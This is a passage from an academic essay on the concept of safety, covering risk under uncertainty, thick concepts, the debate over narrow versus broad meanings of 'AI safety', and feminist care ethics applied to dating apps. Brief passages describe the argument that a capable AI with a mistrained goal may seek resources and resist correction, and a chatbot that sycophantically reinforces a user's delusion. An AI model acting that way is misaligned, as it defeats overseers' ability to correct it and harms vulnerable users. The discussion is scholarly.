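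To isolate the disagreement, suppose the probability can only be 0.1% or 10%, and that 0.1% is ten times as likely. The average is then exactly 1%, so the expected harm is the same as for the firm 1%. Möller, Hansson and Peterson would presumably still call the uncertain case less safe. It is hard to see why for a single decision, because the overall chance that 100 people die is 1% either way.

The difference appears when people repeat the gamble. Suppose a company takes it 20 times by building 20 plants to one design. With a firm 1%, the chance of two or more disasters is about 1.7%. With the doubtful 1%, it is about 5.5%, because a bad design would be bad in all 20 plants. The doubt is also a reason to study the design before building, since there is more to learn than when everyone is sure of the 1%.

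In a chapter of Persson and Sahlin's collection *Risk & Risici* (2008), Nicolas Espinoza and Martin Peterson conclude that there is no reason to believe in risks that are incomparable in principle. Their main argument is that someone facing such risks could make a series of choices certain to leave them worse off. This is a good reason to have a consistent policy for choosing, but I don't think it proves that one of two options must be safer, since people can choose consistently on other grounds, such as cost or consent.

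### Aven's reply

The risk analyst Terje Aven replied in *Safety Is the Antonym of Risk for Some Perspectives of Risk* (2009). Aven agrees that safety is not simply the opposite of expected harm, but thinks the mistake is to define risk as expected harm. If risk means the possible consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them, a poorly understood activity therefore carries more risk, and safety can still be defined as the opposite of risk.

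Much of the dispute is therefore about words. Both sides want analysts to report how good their evidence is, but they disagree about whether that information belongs under "risk" or only under "safety". Aven's usage has gained some acceptance. A 2018 definition from the Society for Risk Analysis calls safety "the antonym of risk". Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) quote it in a study that surveyed 518 people in North America, mostly safety professionals, about the meaning of safety. In their table of definitions, they also credit Möller, Hansson and Peterson with the view that safety is a state of low risk, apparently mistaking the position those three attack for the one they defend.

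The choice of words still matters in practice because many published risk figures are expected values, and a reader who takes "low risk" to mean "safe" may overlook thin evidence. Aven would change what goes into the figures, while Möller, Hansson and Peterson would warn readers that the figures are not enough to decide whether something is safe. Neither remedy determines whose harm matters most or which harms should be counted.

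### Safety as a thick concept

Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls an act cruel, for example, is describing the act and also condemning it. Möller (2009) argues in *Thick Concepts in Practice* that risk and safety are thick concepts.

Most people would accept that "safe" is a word of praise, but Möller makes the stronger claim that nobody can apply it correctly without making a value judgement. By contrast, anyone can calculate body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, without having a view about health. Doctors make a value judgement only when they decide that 25 is too high. Möller thinks that assessing risk requires value judgements about epistemic uncertainty, the distribution of harm, and which harms count, all before there is any result to evaluate.

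On uncertainty, someone has to decide how heavily to weigh thin evidence against a low estimate. The jungle bridges were an example.

The distribution of danger matters because the total can be low while a few people bear most of it. Steel cables along a road save lives overall by stopping cars from leaving it, but they can be deadly to motorcyclists. Sweden and Norway usually take similar approaches to safety, but at one time Norway banned the cables while Sweden was installing more.

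The same problem arises with software that classifies people. Suppose a classifier classifies 95% of 100,000 people correctly and makes 5,000 mistakes. It misclassifies 2,000 of the 10,000 people in one group (20%) and 3,000 of the 90,000 in the other (3.3%). A member of the smaller group is six times as likely to be misclassified.

Now suppose the developers can make only one improvement: halving the mistakes in the larger group, which prevents 1,500, or halving them in the smaller group, which prevents 1,000. If all mistakes are equally bad, the first improvement reduces expected harm more, but it would leave the smaller group with 12 times the error rate of the larger one. With the second, the smaller group's rate would be three times as high. The developers cannot tell from the counts which version is safer overall, because the first is safer on average and the second is safer for the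 people in most danger.

The question of what counts as harm is the least familiar of the three. Driving between two cities might kill more people per journey than flying, but many of the car deaths might be suicides. It seems wrong to count those deaths when telling an ordinary traveller which journey is safer. Yet a suicide and an accident may be physically identical, so excluding the suicides depends on a view about what the word "safety" is for.

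Möller supports the general claim with a version of G. E. Moore's open question argument. Given any purely factual definition of risk, such as expected deaths, a competent speaker can still sensibly ask whether the option with fewer expected deaths is really less risky, which suggests that the definition has left something out. The standard objection is that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Möller replies that the theory of meaning behind this objection supports the open question argument. Even so, the argument is probably best taken as some evidence against a factual definition, not as proof that none could work.

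Safety is evaluative, but it is not just a matter of taste. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on a research project about the philosophy of risk concludes that risk and safety are thick concepts that still have objective dimensions. A drunk driver on an icy road is in danger whatever anyone thinks. Safety also need not be "essentially contested", meaning that people will always dispute its proper use, because people who share the relevant values may well agree.

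### Can analysts measure first and evaluate later?

Many risk analysts think values should enter only after scientists have assessed how large a risk is, when officials decide whether to accept it. Similarly, a tape measure gives a person's height, and a coach decides whether that is tall enough for basketball. These analysts can admit that science has values of its own, such as a preference for simple and testable theories, without concluding that physics is a branch of ethics.

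They also have a sensible reply to each of Möller's three aspects. They can report a range instead of a single probability, give error rates for each group separately, and publish accident figures with and without suicides. All of these are factual results that an outsider can check. Keeping values out of the measurement also prevents a manufacturer from adjusting them to make a dangerous product look safe.

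A Danish case suggests that the separation is difficult in practice. In another chapter of *Risk & Risici*, Birgitte Wandall compares two assessments of whether trans fats damage health, one by Denmark's nutrition council in 2003 and the other by the European Food Safety Authority in 2004. The two bodies cited the same studies and largely agreed on how to interpret them, but reached very different conclusions. Wandall attributes the difference to two questions of value: which part of the population to focus on, and how sure to be before concluding that something is harmful.

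A defender of the two-stage view could say that both bodies should have reported the effects on each part of the population, along with the strength of the evidence, and left politicians to decide what counted as "harmful". This would have helped, but someone would still have had to choose which groups to report, and few ministers could do much with a long table of ranges and no conclusion. Separating evidence from judgement looks more achievable for individual measurements than for an overall verdict that something is safe.

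### When to follow the experts

If values enter the assessment itself, experts may know the most about a risk without having the final say on it. *Should we follow the experts' advice?* (Möller, 2009) criticises the claim that the public should follow experts' advice whenever the experts have the best knowledge of the risk. Even setting aside outside considerations, Möller finds the claim incorrect because the best available knowledge may not be good enough. For example, a company's chemists may know more than anyone else about a new solvent and still have only six months of data on it. Whether that is enough is not purely a question of chemistry, because it depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

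Scientific habits can make this worse. Scientists usually demand strong evidence before they accept that an effect exists, which helps keep false findings out of textbooks. If they apply the same standard to a suspected poison, people may keep consuming it while the evidence accumulates.

The argument has limits. People can use it to say that the evidence is too thin, but not to substitute facts of their own. Psychologists have found that people often treat exposure to chemicals as all or nothing, regardless of dose, which is a factual mistake. Caution can also be dangerous. Someone who refuses a new vaccine because the data are limited still faces the disease, and the evidence of its dangers may be very good.

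The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that officials should rely on cost-benefit analysis partly because it corrects the public's biases. Erman and Möller (2018) report that the philosopher Andreas Christiansen examined this argument and found it inadequate. In any case, correcting these biases would help only if the experts' estimates were reliable.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed evidence from several disciplines and concluded that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for well-understood, local causal mechanisms. Combining the judgements of several experts can improve the result, though they found no evidence that complicated ways of processing those judgements beat simple ones. On this view, an engineer's prediction of when a familiar pump will wear out deserves more deference than the same engineer's prediction of how often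 an entirely new kind of plant will have a serious accident.

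## Whether the concept of safety should be narrow or broad

In March 2024, a committee that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what "AI safety" should cover. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports opposing views of how the term was changing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, thought people were stretching it to include problems such as unfair bank loans. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said it had always covered a mixture of problems and that others were trying to narrow it.

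Yudkowsky and Nelson could agree on every fact about biased loans and dangerous machines and still disagree about what "safety" should cover. This might be a dispute about values that no argument can settle, or a confusion they could clear up by using a second word.

### Gallie's seven conditions

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, tried to explain why some disputes about words never end, even though both sides argue sensibly. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

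Gallie imagines a bowling game with no points, no judges and no season. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, another in spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions", meaning that it plays the game best, and try to win over everyone else. No rule can settle whether fast bowling is better than straight bowling. But a brilliant display of speed can give a wavering supporter of another team a good reason to switch, and other supporters can recognise that the reason is a good one without switching.

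Gallie lists seven conditions for a concept of this kind. The table sets safety beside democracy, one of Gallie's own cases.

| Condition | Democracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The word praises an achievement | People ask of any major policy whether it is democratic | Calling a bridge safe praises it as well as describing it |
| 2. The achievement has several parts | Power to remove governments, equal access to office, active participation | Few injuries, good evidence, a fair spread of the danger |
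| 3. People can rank the parts differently | Some put elections first, others participation | Some put total deaths first, others the people in most danger |
| 4. New circumstances change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Reformers raise or lower their targets | Few people drafting standards in 1990 had chatbots in mind |
| 5. Each side knows its use has rivals and defends it against them | Yes | Yes for AI, seldom for ladders |
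| 6. All sides claim the same original model | A long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality | Doubtful |
| 7. Rivalry between the sides plausibly improves the achievement | Gallie is unsure | Unproven |

Safety meets the first four conditions fairly easily. Whether it meets the fifth depends on the subject. Two people who argue about whether a ladder is safe usually agree on what would settle it, such as a heavier test load. People also argue about what the word "safety" should cover, but mainly in newer areas such as AI.

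The sixth condition is the hardest for safety to meet. In *When I say essentially contested concept*, Bowker (2026) applies Gallie's idea to professionalism in medicine, where both camps claim the physician William Osler as their ancestor but disagree about how much weight to give each part of what he stood for. AI safety has no such shared ancestor. Some researchers look back to early warnings about superintelligence, Nelson credits academic researchers and the trust-and-safety teams at technology companies, and safety engineers look to aviation and nuclear power. Perhaps everyone admires the safety record of airlines, but people who fear that AI will resist control doubt how much they can learn from it.

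As for Gallie's seventh condition, rivalry improves arguments only if the rivals listen to each other. Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorship stays within one community, which is a bad sign, though people can learn from opponents without writing papers with them. Gallie also admits that rivalry can do more harm than good.

Gallie's first five conditions define an essentially contested concept, and the last two distinguish it from a word that is simply confused. A critic of the bowling example could say that the teams only imagine they are playing the same game. Gallie answers that they all learned it from the same model. If AI safety has no shared model, people who disagree about what it means may only imagine they are discussing the same concept.

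### One word or several

*Verbal Disputes*, by Chalmers, suggests testing whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. If the two sides define the word differently, each definition gets its own numbered term. In an example from William James, a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Once they distinguish passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel from passing in front of it, beside it and behind it, they have nothing left to argue about.

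Let "safety-1" mean a low chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and "safety-2" a low risk of any harm from AI. Yudkowsky and Nelson could then agree that a biased loan model has safety-1 but lacks safety-2. They might still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, whether the same research helps with both problems, how to divide funding, and whose advice governments should take. These are real disagreements, and people can discuss them more clearly without the word "safety".

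Some people will still use the word "safety" without specifying which sense they mean, and Chalmers concedes that this can matter. Philosophers can distinguish several senses of "torture", but whether the public counts an act as torture may seriously affect how people treat it. The word "safety" has a similar but milder effect, since a government that founds a safety institute will tend to fund whatever is called safety.

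Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe how such arguments work. Two cooks taste the same chilli and agree exactly how hot it is, but one calls it spicy and the other says it isn't. They may well mean different things by "spicy", yet their disagreement is real, because what they call spicy affects whether anyone adds more chilli. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which speakers argue about how to use a word by using it. Marques (2017), in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can’t Do*, doubts that this can fully explain disputes about value. The idea does seem to fit much of the dispute over AI safety, including Yudkowsky's complaint, which is openly about names.

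Using separate terms for the narrow and broad meanings of "safety" is possible and would remove some confusion. But it would not settle which meaning should keep the word "safety" and the money and attention that come with it.

### Measuring the change from engineering

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, compare current talk about AI with an older meaning of safety from safety science, the discipline behind much industrial safety practice. This older meaning closely matches the ISO/IEC definition. In it, "health" mostly refers to death and bodily injury, along with severe psychological injury such as trauma.

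Fearnley and Habli give three reasons for starting with safety science. Many writers treat AI safety as an extension of it. Industrial standards, including the main ones for electronic safety systems and for cars, already use its definition of safety. Its practitioners also broadly agree on what the word means, which makes changes in its meaning easier to see. Fearnley and Habli accept that the field has other definitions too.

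The psychologist Nick Haslam calls the gradual widening of ideas about harm "concept creep". In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker child. The word later spread downwards to milder acts, including unintentional ones and single incidents. It also spread sideways to new kinds of cases, such as adults who shun a colleague at work. Fearnley and Habli find both kinds of spread in the concept of AI safety. It has spread downwards to cover chatbots that leave users anxious or dependent, and social media feeds that encourage compulsive use. It has spread sideways to biased hiring and lending, and to propaganda that undermines elections. They also count the fear that a superintelligent system will escape human control as sideways spread.

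This last example weakens the argument from tradition for reserving "safety" for catastrophes, because catastrophe researchers are also newcomers compared with engineers.

Safety engineers have always counted killing people as a harm, so extinction may not be a new kind of harm. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. That is a good reason to treat permanent disempowerment as new, but extinction itself looks more like an old harm on a new scale.

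The baseline also comes from a neighbouring field. If "AI safety" was about catastrophe from the start, catastrophe was not a later addition. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger (2026) writes that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015, partly to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger says they popularised "existential safety" to get the original meaning back after the term became diluted. This is one participant's recollection. If it is right, some of the broadening began among the catastrophe researchers, which counts against Yudkowsky's guess that researchers on bias are broadening such terms to end work on extinction.

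Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are comparing safety in general with AI safety, as well as tracing change over time. They collect examples but do not count how often people used the word "safety" in each sense each year. Their examples show clearly that the two fields now use the word differently, but are weaker evidence of a gradual change within either field.

They describe drawbacks of the change without calling it progress or decline. One is that the term "safety" becomes overloaded. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the philosopher John Tasioulas remarked that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Researchers have also split into factions, and some do not want their work on reliable systems associated with the movements behind the concern about extinction. And if "safety" covers every good quality, it becomes harder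 to test for safety or to notice when a developer has sacrificed it for something else. Companies can then present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, a practice known as safetywashing.

The benefits depend partly on people saying which harms they mean. In industries such as nuclear power, a developer may have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Traditionally, these arguments were mostly about physical harm, and readers could assume so. If safety might include bias or distress, the developer has to state which harms the argument covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

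### Any harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. It treats a concept as a tool that people can redesign, so finding that most researchers use the term differently would not refute their proposal.

They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. They reject two narrower definitions, one that limits the field to catastrophes, mostly from future systems, and one that limits it to the methods of safety engineering. They think many researchers would endorse the broad definition if asked, but work as though one of the narrow ones were true.

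The first part of their argument is that a good concept of safety should explain why the field's central projects belong together. Much of this work involves experiments on existing models, such as looking inside them to see how they reach an answer or checking whether hostile inputs can make them misbehave. These experiments apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. The engineering definition leaves out other central work, including philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, and proposals to license the largest models.

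The second part of the argument is that a good concept of safety should help to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first backs whichever projects it expects to reduce harm from AI the most. The second considers only projects about future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first should reduce harm the most, because the other two rule out some useful projects before comparing them.

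A natural worry is that the first community would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophes would lose only their automatic priority. If work on them prevents more harm than other work, it will win on merit. (They suspect that it does not.)

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the first community does better because the example assumes its members choose projects on merit. Real funders with a broad definition might instead chase headlines or prefer harms that are easy to measure. The comparison also leaves out the other fields working alongside a narrow one. Cardiologists can ignore cancer without making cancer patients worse off because there are also oncologists. The comparison should therefore consider how much harm all the fields prevent together.

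Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that cardiologists do not call their specialty "medicine", and that a health minister who wants medical advice does not consult only cardiologists. This seems right as a point about the name "AI safety", because officials who believe that AI safety experts are people who study catastrophes may write rules without hearing from anyone who studies discrimination or privacy. The analogy gives less support to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's recommendation that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, since hospitals keep separate departments and nobody concludes that only one of them practises medicine.

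Their definition is also narrower than Tasioulas's complaint might suggest. It leaves out work on whether those who use AI to govern have a legitimate claim to power, on compensating people whom AI has already harmed, and on ways for AI to make life better. It also leaves out explanations that people are owed even though nobody expects the explanations to prevent harm.

### The case for a field about catastrophe

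The narrow view starts from the expectation that, as AI systems improve, developers will let them pursue longer tasks with less supervision. Training sometimes gives a system a goal that only resembles the intended one. For a very wide range of goals, it helps to have more resources and to avoid being switched off. A capable enough system with the wrong goal may therefore work against the people trying to correct it, and it might succeed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise this argument and count work on this problem as AI safety, although they oppose limiting the field to it.

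If the argument has even a small chance of being right, the expected harm is very large. A one-in-1,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive would amount to eight million expected deaths. A research programme that reduced that chance by a hundredth of its size would save 80,000 lives in expectation, before counting anyone not yet born. Few projects on ordinary harms could match this. The estimate is weak, however, because both figures are invented and there is no record of past human extinctions to check them against.

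One argument for the narrow view depends less on such figures: the harms it focuses on are irreversible. A bank that has wrongly refused a thousand loans can reopen the applications and pay compensation, but nobody can do this after an extinction or a permanent loss of control. Researchers have to prevent such a disaster without having seen one, using theory and experiments on weaker systems. The people at risk are also poorly placed to press for protection, because they cannot complain or sue after a disaster that kills them, as refused borrowers can.

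Technical and social problems also require different expertise. One technical problem is how to supervise a system whose work is too difficult for people to check. In one proposed method, two copies of a model debate an answer in front of a human judge, who may be able to tell which side won without being able to work out the answer alone. Someone who has spent ten years on such methods will usually know little about mortgage lending, and a specialist in lending law will usually know little about supervising AI systems.

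Institutions outside AI safety already deal with many ordinary harms. US law has prohibited racial discrimination in lending since the 1970s, whereas law on losing control of AI is much newer. Albergotti points out that the US workplace safety agency protects workers from physical harm, and asks readers to imagine it also handling discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions, a combination no single agency could handle well.

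These are strong reasons to have specialists in catastrophe, but weaker reasons to give those specialists the general name "safety". The agency in Albergotti's example deals with *workplace* safety, and nobody infers that food and aircraft have nothing to do with safety. The point about existing law would also rule out work on biological weapons, which governments banned decades ago, yet few catastrophe researchers would drop the subject for that reason. Even where discrimination is illegal, somebody still has to find the bias in a particular model.

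Drawing the boundary too firmly is also risky. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that some feared catastrophes are larger versions of familiar harms. If AI permanently undermined democratic government, for example, the damage might begin with the kind of misinformation that researchers on social harms already study. They add that a company could praise safety, meaning only the prevention of distant disasters, while resisting rules about its current products. Critics of the broad and narrow meanings thus each accuse the other side of making safetywashing easier.

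### Separate names for separate problems

Yudkowsky proposes using one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for ensuring that banks' AI systems lend fairly, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, likewise told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should simply talk about deepfakes. This position depends only on the assumptions that the problems differ in their causes and remedies and that a shared name encourages people to confuse them, so it doesn't require a theory of what safety is.

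Supporters of a narrow concept of safety have tried several names for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2023), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a post on "AI notkilleveryoneism", giving "alignment" in brackets as its equivalent. The name is clear, but governments seem unlikely to adopt it.

New names also drift in meaning. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post by a writer worried about catastrophe, recommends "alignment" over "safety" but also predicts that "alignment" may soon need replacing. Krueger recalls a researcher who said they worked on alignment and not on "that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse. A defender of separate names can reply that a name that works for five years is still useful.

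The effect of a split on public attention is less clear. Supporters of a broad term fear that discrimination would be neglected without the safety label, while supporters of a narrow one fear that a broad label draws work on bioweapons into arguments about "woke AI". Nelson disputes the second fear because worries about teenagers' mental health and fraud against the elderly have some support in both US parties. Krueger thinks the association with "wokeness" did harm the term, and that the Trump administration and technology interests used that association to dismiss concerns as different as unemployment and extinction. Some people then changed the label to "AI security".

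Researchers concerned with catastrophe, at least, may not need the broad label "AI safety". *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes a campaign in which the group ControlAI spoke openly to British lawmakers about extinction and superintelligence. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 of them backed the campaign. Evidently, some politicians are not put off by plain language about these risks. But nobody gave a comparable group of lawmakers the same briefing under the heading "AI safety", and supporting a campaign is a much smaller commitment than funding an institute.

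"AI safety" should probably have a broad meaning, and the fields within it should have precise names. Most people who hear that a product is safe will assume it won't hurt them, however specialists define the word. Researchers lose little by saying "loss of control" or "lending discrimination" when that is what they study. The main difficulty is that agreeing on a definition would not settle how to divide a single "AI safety" budget among these fields.

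### Three hard cases

The positions agree more about some harms than others.

| Case | Safety-science baseline | Any harm from AI | Catastrophe only | Separate names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loan model that is biased by race | Outside | Inside | Outside | Lending discrimination |
| A chatbot that deepens a user's delusion | Inside if the injury is severe | Inside | Outside | Mental-health harm |
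| A pathogen that someone designs with AI | Inside | Inside | Inside if it could kill on a vast scale | Biosecurity |

The engineering definition does not fit in the table because it classifies work by method. In all three cases, it would include tests on the model and exclude, for example, a proposal for a new law.

Under most of the positions, it is clear whether the loan model is a safety problem, and Yudkowsky uses fair lending as his example of an issue that needs another name. A regulator could act against the bank under lending law whichever position prevailed, so the label matters mainly for who studies the problem and who pays for the research. Even the broad definition covers only part of the case. Suppose the model predicts defaults accurately but approves fewer Black applicants, because past discrimination left them with less wealth. People may disagree about whether these refusals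 are wrong, and if so, in what way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that safety research mostly assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. On their account, much of the work that questions those assumptions would therefore fall outside AI safety, and so would deciding what the bank owes the people it refused.

Suppose a man believes that his neighbours are spying on him, and night after night a chatbot agrees and suggests further evidence. If he ends up in hospital, the harm probably counts as severe psychological injury under the baseline. If he only becomes lonelier and more suspicious, it probably doesn't, although the chatbot did the same thing in both cases. A severity threshold works worst here, because a developer has to decide how the chatbot should reply before knowing how ill the user will become.

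The catastrophe-only view excludes the case, but its argument from scale is weaker than it looks. A chatbot with a billion users that seriously worsened the delusions of one in 100,000 would harm 10,000 people. That is far from extinction, but too many people to treat as an isolated accident. The cause may also interest researchers who fear that powerful systems will acquire the wrong goals. If developers trained the chatbot to give answers that users like, and this user liked agreement, the training rewarded something close to the intended goal but not the same, which is the kind of mistake those researchers study.

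Nobody doubts the importance of preventing a terrorist from using a chatbot to help make a pathogen, yet the narrow names for safety fit this case badly. The terrorist has not lost control of the chatbot, and the chatbot may have no goals of its own. "Having AIs not kill everyone" does not obviously cover an attack in which people do the killing and most of humanity might survive. Because the attack is deliberate, some writers would call it a security problem. Someone who limits safety to catastrophes must also say whether a weaker pathogen that kills twenty people counts, since the developer would try to block both with much the same measures.

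One of those measures is to remove dangerous material from the training text, and developers can use the same method against hate speech. This partly supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's point about shared causes, but deciding which passages about viruses to remove takes a biologist. Other protections have little to do with the model, such as having companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying. "Biosecurity" is the more useful name for that work, and the people who do it were using the term long before chatbots existed.

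## Safety as something people make together: feminist accounts of care and protection

Debates about whether "AI safety" should be narrow or broad are mostly about which harms experts should prevent. Feminist writers on violence have tended to start with what people already do to protect themselves and each other. Many take a relational view, in which people and institutions create or destroy safety through their dealings with one another, so no device is safe by itself.

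Leveson also denies that safety is a property of individual components, but feminist writers focus more on power. In their examples, the person at risk usually has less power than whoever offers the protection, and often has to give something up to get it. These writers do not share a single theory, and a reader can accept some of their claims and reject others.

### Safety work

The British sociologist Liz Kelly interviewed 60 women for *Surviving Sexual Violence* (1988) and argued that sexual violence forms a continuum. She meant that flashing, groping, pressure to have sex and rape are all ways in which men intimidate or control women, and that women experience them as shading into one another. The continuum does not rank these acts by seriousness. A woman followed home by a stranger may be terrified even if he never touches her, because she cannot know at the time how the incident will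 end.

"Safety work" is the effort people make to prevent such incidents, such as taking the longer route home or texting a friend on arrival. *Surveillance does not Equal Safety* (Stardust, Gillett and Albury, 2022) cites Kelly for the term. De and colleagues credit it to the criminologists Harris and Woodlock, who wrote about survivors of domestic violence coping with a partner's control over their digital lives.

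Fiona Vera-Gray argues in *The Right Amount of Panic* (2018) that safety work is invisible when it succeeds. If a woman crosses the road to avoid a man and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether she prevented an assault or made a pointless detour. Such precautions show up in crime figures only when they fail.

Suppose 1,000 women live near a park, and crossing it after dark would save each of them 15 minutes on the way home. If 900 go round it, they lose 225 hours a night between them. Two of the 100 who cross it are attacked in a year. That is a risk of one in 500 across all 1,000 women, which may sound tolerable, but one in 50 among those who use the park. If those 100 also avoided the park, it would have no attacks and a perfect safety record.

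A statistician could deal with much of this by dividing the number of attacks by the number of people who use the park, and by asking people who don't use it what they avoid. Vera-Gray's argument is a reason to measure more things. The amount of safety work is also a poor measure of danger. Women face more violence from men they know than from strangers in parks, so some of the effort probably goes into avoiding the smaller risk, though a woman who overestimates the danger still loses the 15 minutes.

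### Noticing a need and seeing how the help lands

The political theorist Joan Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), divides care into four stages. Someone notices a need, someone takes responsibility for it, someone does the work, and the recipient responds. Care can fail at any stage. Tronto also observes that the work often falls to people with little power, while those with more power can remain unaware that anyone is doing it.

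Care ethics helps us understand the case of the man whose chatbot agrees that his neighbours are spying on him. Suppose the company teaches the chatbot to suggest a helpline whenever a user sounds paranoid. The company has noticed a need, accepted some responsibility and acted. A standard test might measure how often the chatbot gives the number. Tronto's last stage requires the company to find out whether users like him ring the helpline, whether anybody answers, and whether the suggestion makes them more suspicious.

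Care can be paternalistic, because carers may assume they know best. Tronto recognises this danger, and attention to the recipient's response is meant to reduce it. But the response can be misleading. The man might say that the chatbot helps him most when it agrees with him, and patients who took zolpidem could feel wide awake while still too impaired to drive. In both cases a good carer would have to doubt what the recipient reports.

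Care ethics has no rule for when to rely on the recipient's judgment. Recipients are usually the best judges of whether help was humiliating or came too late, but they are much worse at judging the level of a drug in their own blood. A safety team therefore needs to ask them about their experience and also run checks, such as blood tests, for problems they can't reliably detect themselves.

### Protection in return for obedience

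In *The Logic of Masculinist Protection* (2003), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young pictures a household in which a good man guards his wife and children against bad men outside. Because he faces the danger, he decides what the family must do about it, and they defer to him. Young argues that this arrangement itself subordinates the family, even if he is brave and loving.

Young argued that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US government took on the role of a protective husband and father, with citizens in the position of the wife and children. In exchange for protection, citizens were expected to accept more surveillance and ask fewer questions. Anyone who objected could seem ungrateful, or even a danger to the rest.

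Protection doesn't always require obedience. A water company that filters out cholera requires only that customers pay their bills. Obedience is also sometimes reasonable, as when a lifeguard orders swimmers out of the sea, but the lifeguard has authority only at the beach, and the swimmers can complain to the council afterwards. Young's criticism is stronger where the protector also decides how serious the threat is and how long the emergency lasts, and where the people being protected cannot dismiss the protector. It is strongest when the protector is the main danger, as in a violent marriage.

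### From security to safety

Designers of secure computer systems usually begin with a threat model, a description of who might attack the system and how. In *Safety as a Grand Challenge in Pervasive Computing*, Strohmayer, Bellini and Slupska (2022) object that conventional threat models focus on adversaries who attack over a network, and so overlook dangers to particular social groups. They propose a shift from security to safety, and examine trust and "abusability", which is roughly how easily someone can use a product to harm another person.

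A phone-controlled door lock illustrates the difference. It may resist every hacker and still let a man lock his former partner out of her home because the account is in his name. The lock is working as its designers intended, because they treated the account holder as the owner. De and colleagues take their distinction between deliberate threats and harmful situations from this article.

A security engineer could answer that the former partner is a deliberate threat, and that a better threat model would include him. This seems right, and security researchers can do it without renaming their field. Harms with no adversary, such as a workplace that makes its staff ill, are a stronger reason to use the word "safety". Even with the lock, though, knowing about the former partner is only part of the solution. Somebody has to decide who counts as the owner when a couple separates, and whether the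 company should believe a distressed caller.

### What dating-app users counted as safe

Dating apps bring several of these ideas together. Stardust and colleagues draw on two Australian studies of the people who use them.

Rosalie Gillett interviewed 17 women in Brisbane, aged 18 to 30, who had experienced what they described as intrusive behaviour by men while using Tinder. The women looked back through their use of the app with Gillett, who also examined its features. Kath Albury's team studied app users of diverse genders and sexualities, aged 18 to 35, through a survey of 382 people, workshops with 32 and interviews with 24. It asked people what made them feel safer or less safe, instead of assuming the apps were dangerous.

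The women in Gillett's study most often described messages that insulted their looks or demanded sex. Some had also been stalked, or physically or sexually assaulted. The women tended to regard the messages as normal, and one called them "just typical guy stuff". Another had not reported men to Tinder partly because she feared her experiences were not "dramatic enough or bad enough". A company that judged the problem by counting reports would therefore have underestimated it, as one would expect from Kelly's continuum.

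The women did considerable safety work when dating online. They turned off location tracking on their phones but told friends where they were going on a date. They looked up matches on other sites and asked questions to bring out a man's attitudes. Because they could do this before meeting anyone, some felt that online dating could be safer than meeting men offline.

Tinder's response to reports did badly by Tronto's standards. The reporting tool was hidden behind three dots in a corner of the screen. The helplines it listed were American, although the app operated in more than 190 countries. People who reported someone did not learn the outcome, and one woman found she could match with the same man again a few days later. Tinder has since changed its reporting tool and its safety advice.

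Albury's participants used "safety" to cover consent and safer sex, but also racism, transphobia, stigma against sex workers, and feeling rejected. They disagreed about which safety features an app should have. Many treated a profile without a face as a warning sign, perhaps of someone cheating on a partner. Some men looking for men pointed out that a headless photograph could be a precaution, especially for someone in a rural area or a community that did not accept gay relationships.

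Neither study can show how common these experiences are. Gillett chose women who had already experienced intrusive behaviour, and Stardust and colleagues say that their findings do not represent all users. Neither study measured whether any app feature raised or lowered the number of assaults. They are better evidence about what app companies fail to ask. It is doubtful whether everything the participants mentioned belongs under safety. A dating app can remove racist messages but cannot protect people from rejection, since users must be free to turn each other down.

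### When a safety feature endangers someone

Several app companies and police forces have responded to reports of violence by proposing closer checks on users. Stardust and colleagues argue that these checks can leave some people worse off.

| Measure | Danger it is meant to reduce | Who may be less safe |
|---|---|---|
| Legal names or identity documents | False profiles | People hiding from a violent former partner; trans users whose documents show an old name |
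| Background checks on matches | Dates with violent people | People with records for non-violent offences; groups that the police arrest more often |
| Police access to reports made in the app | Repeat offenders | Survivors who do not want to involve the police; gay users in countries that prosecute them |
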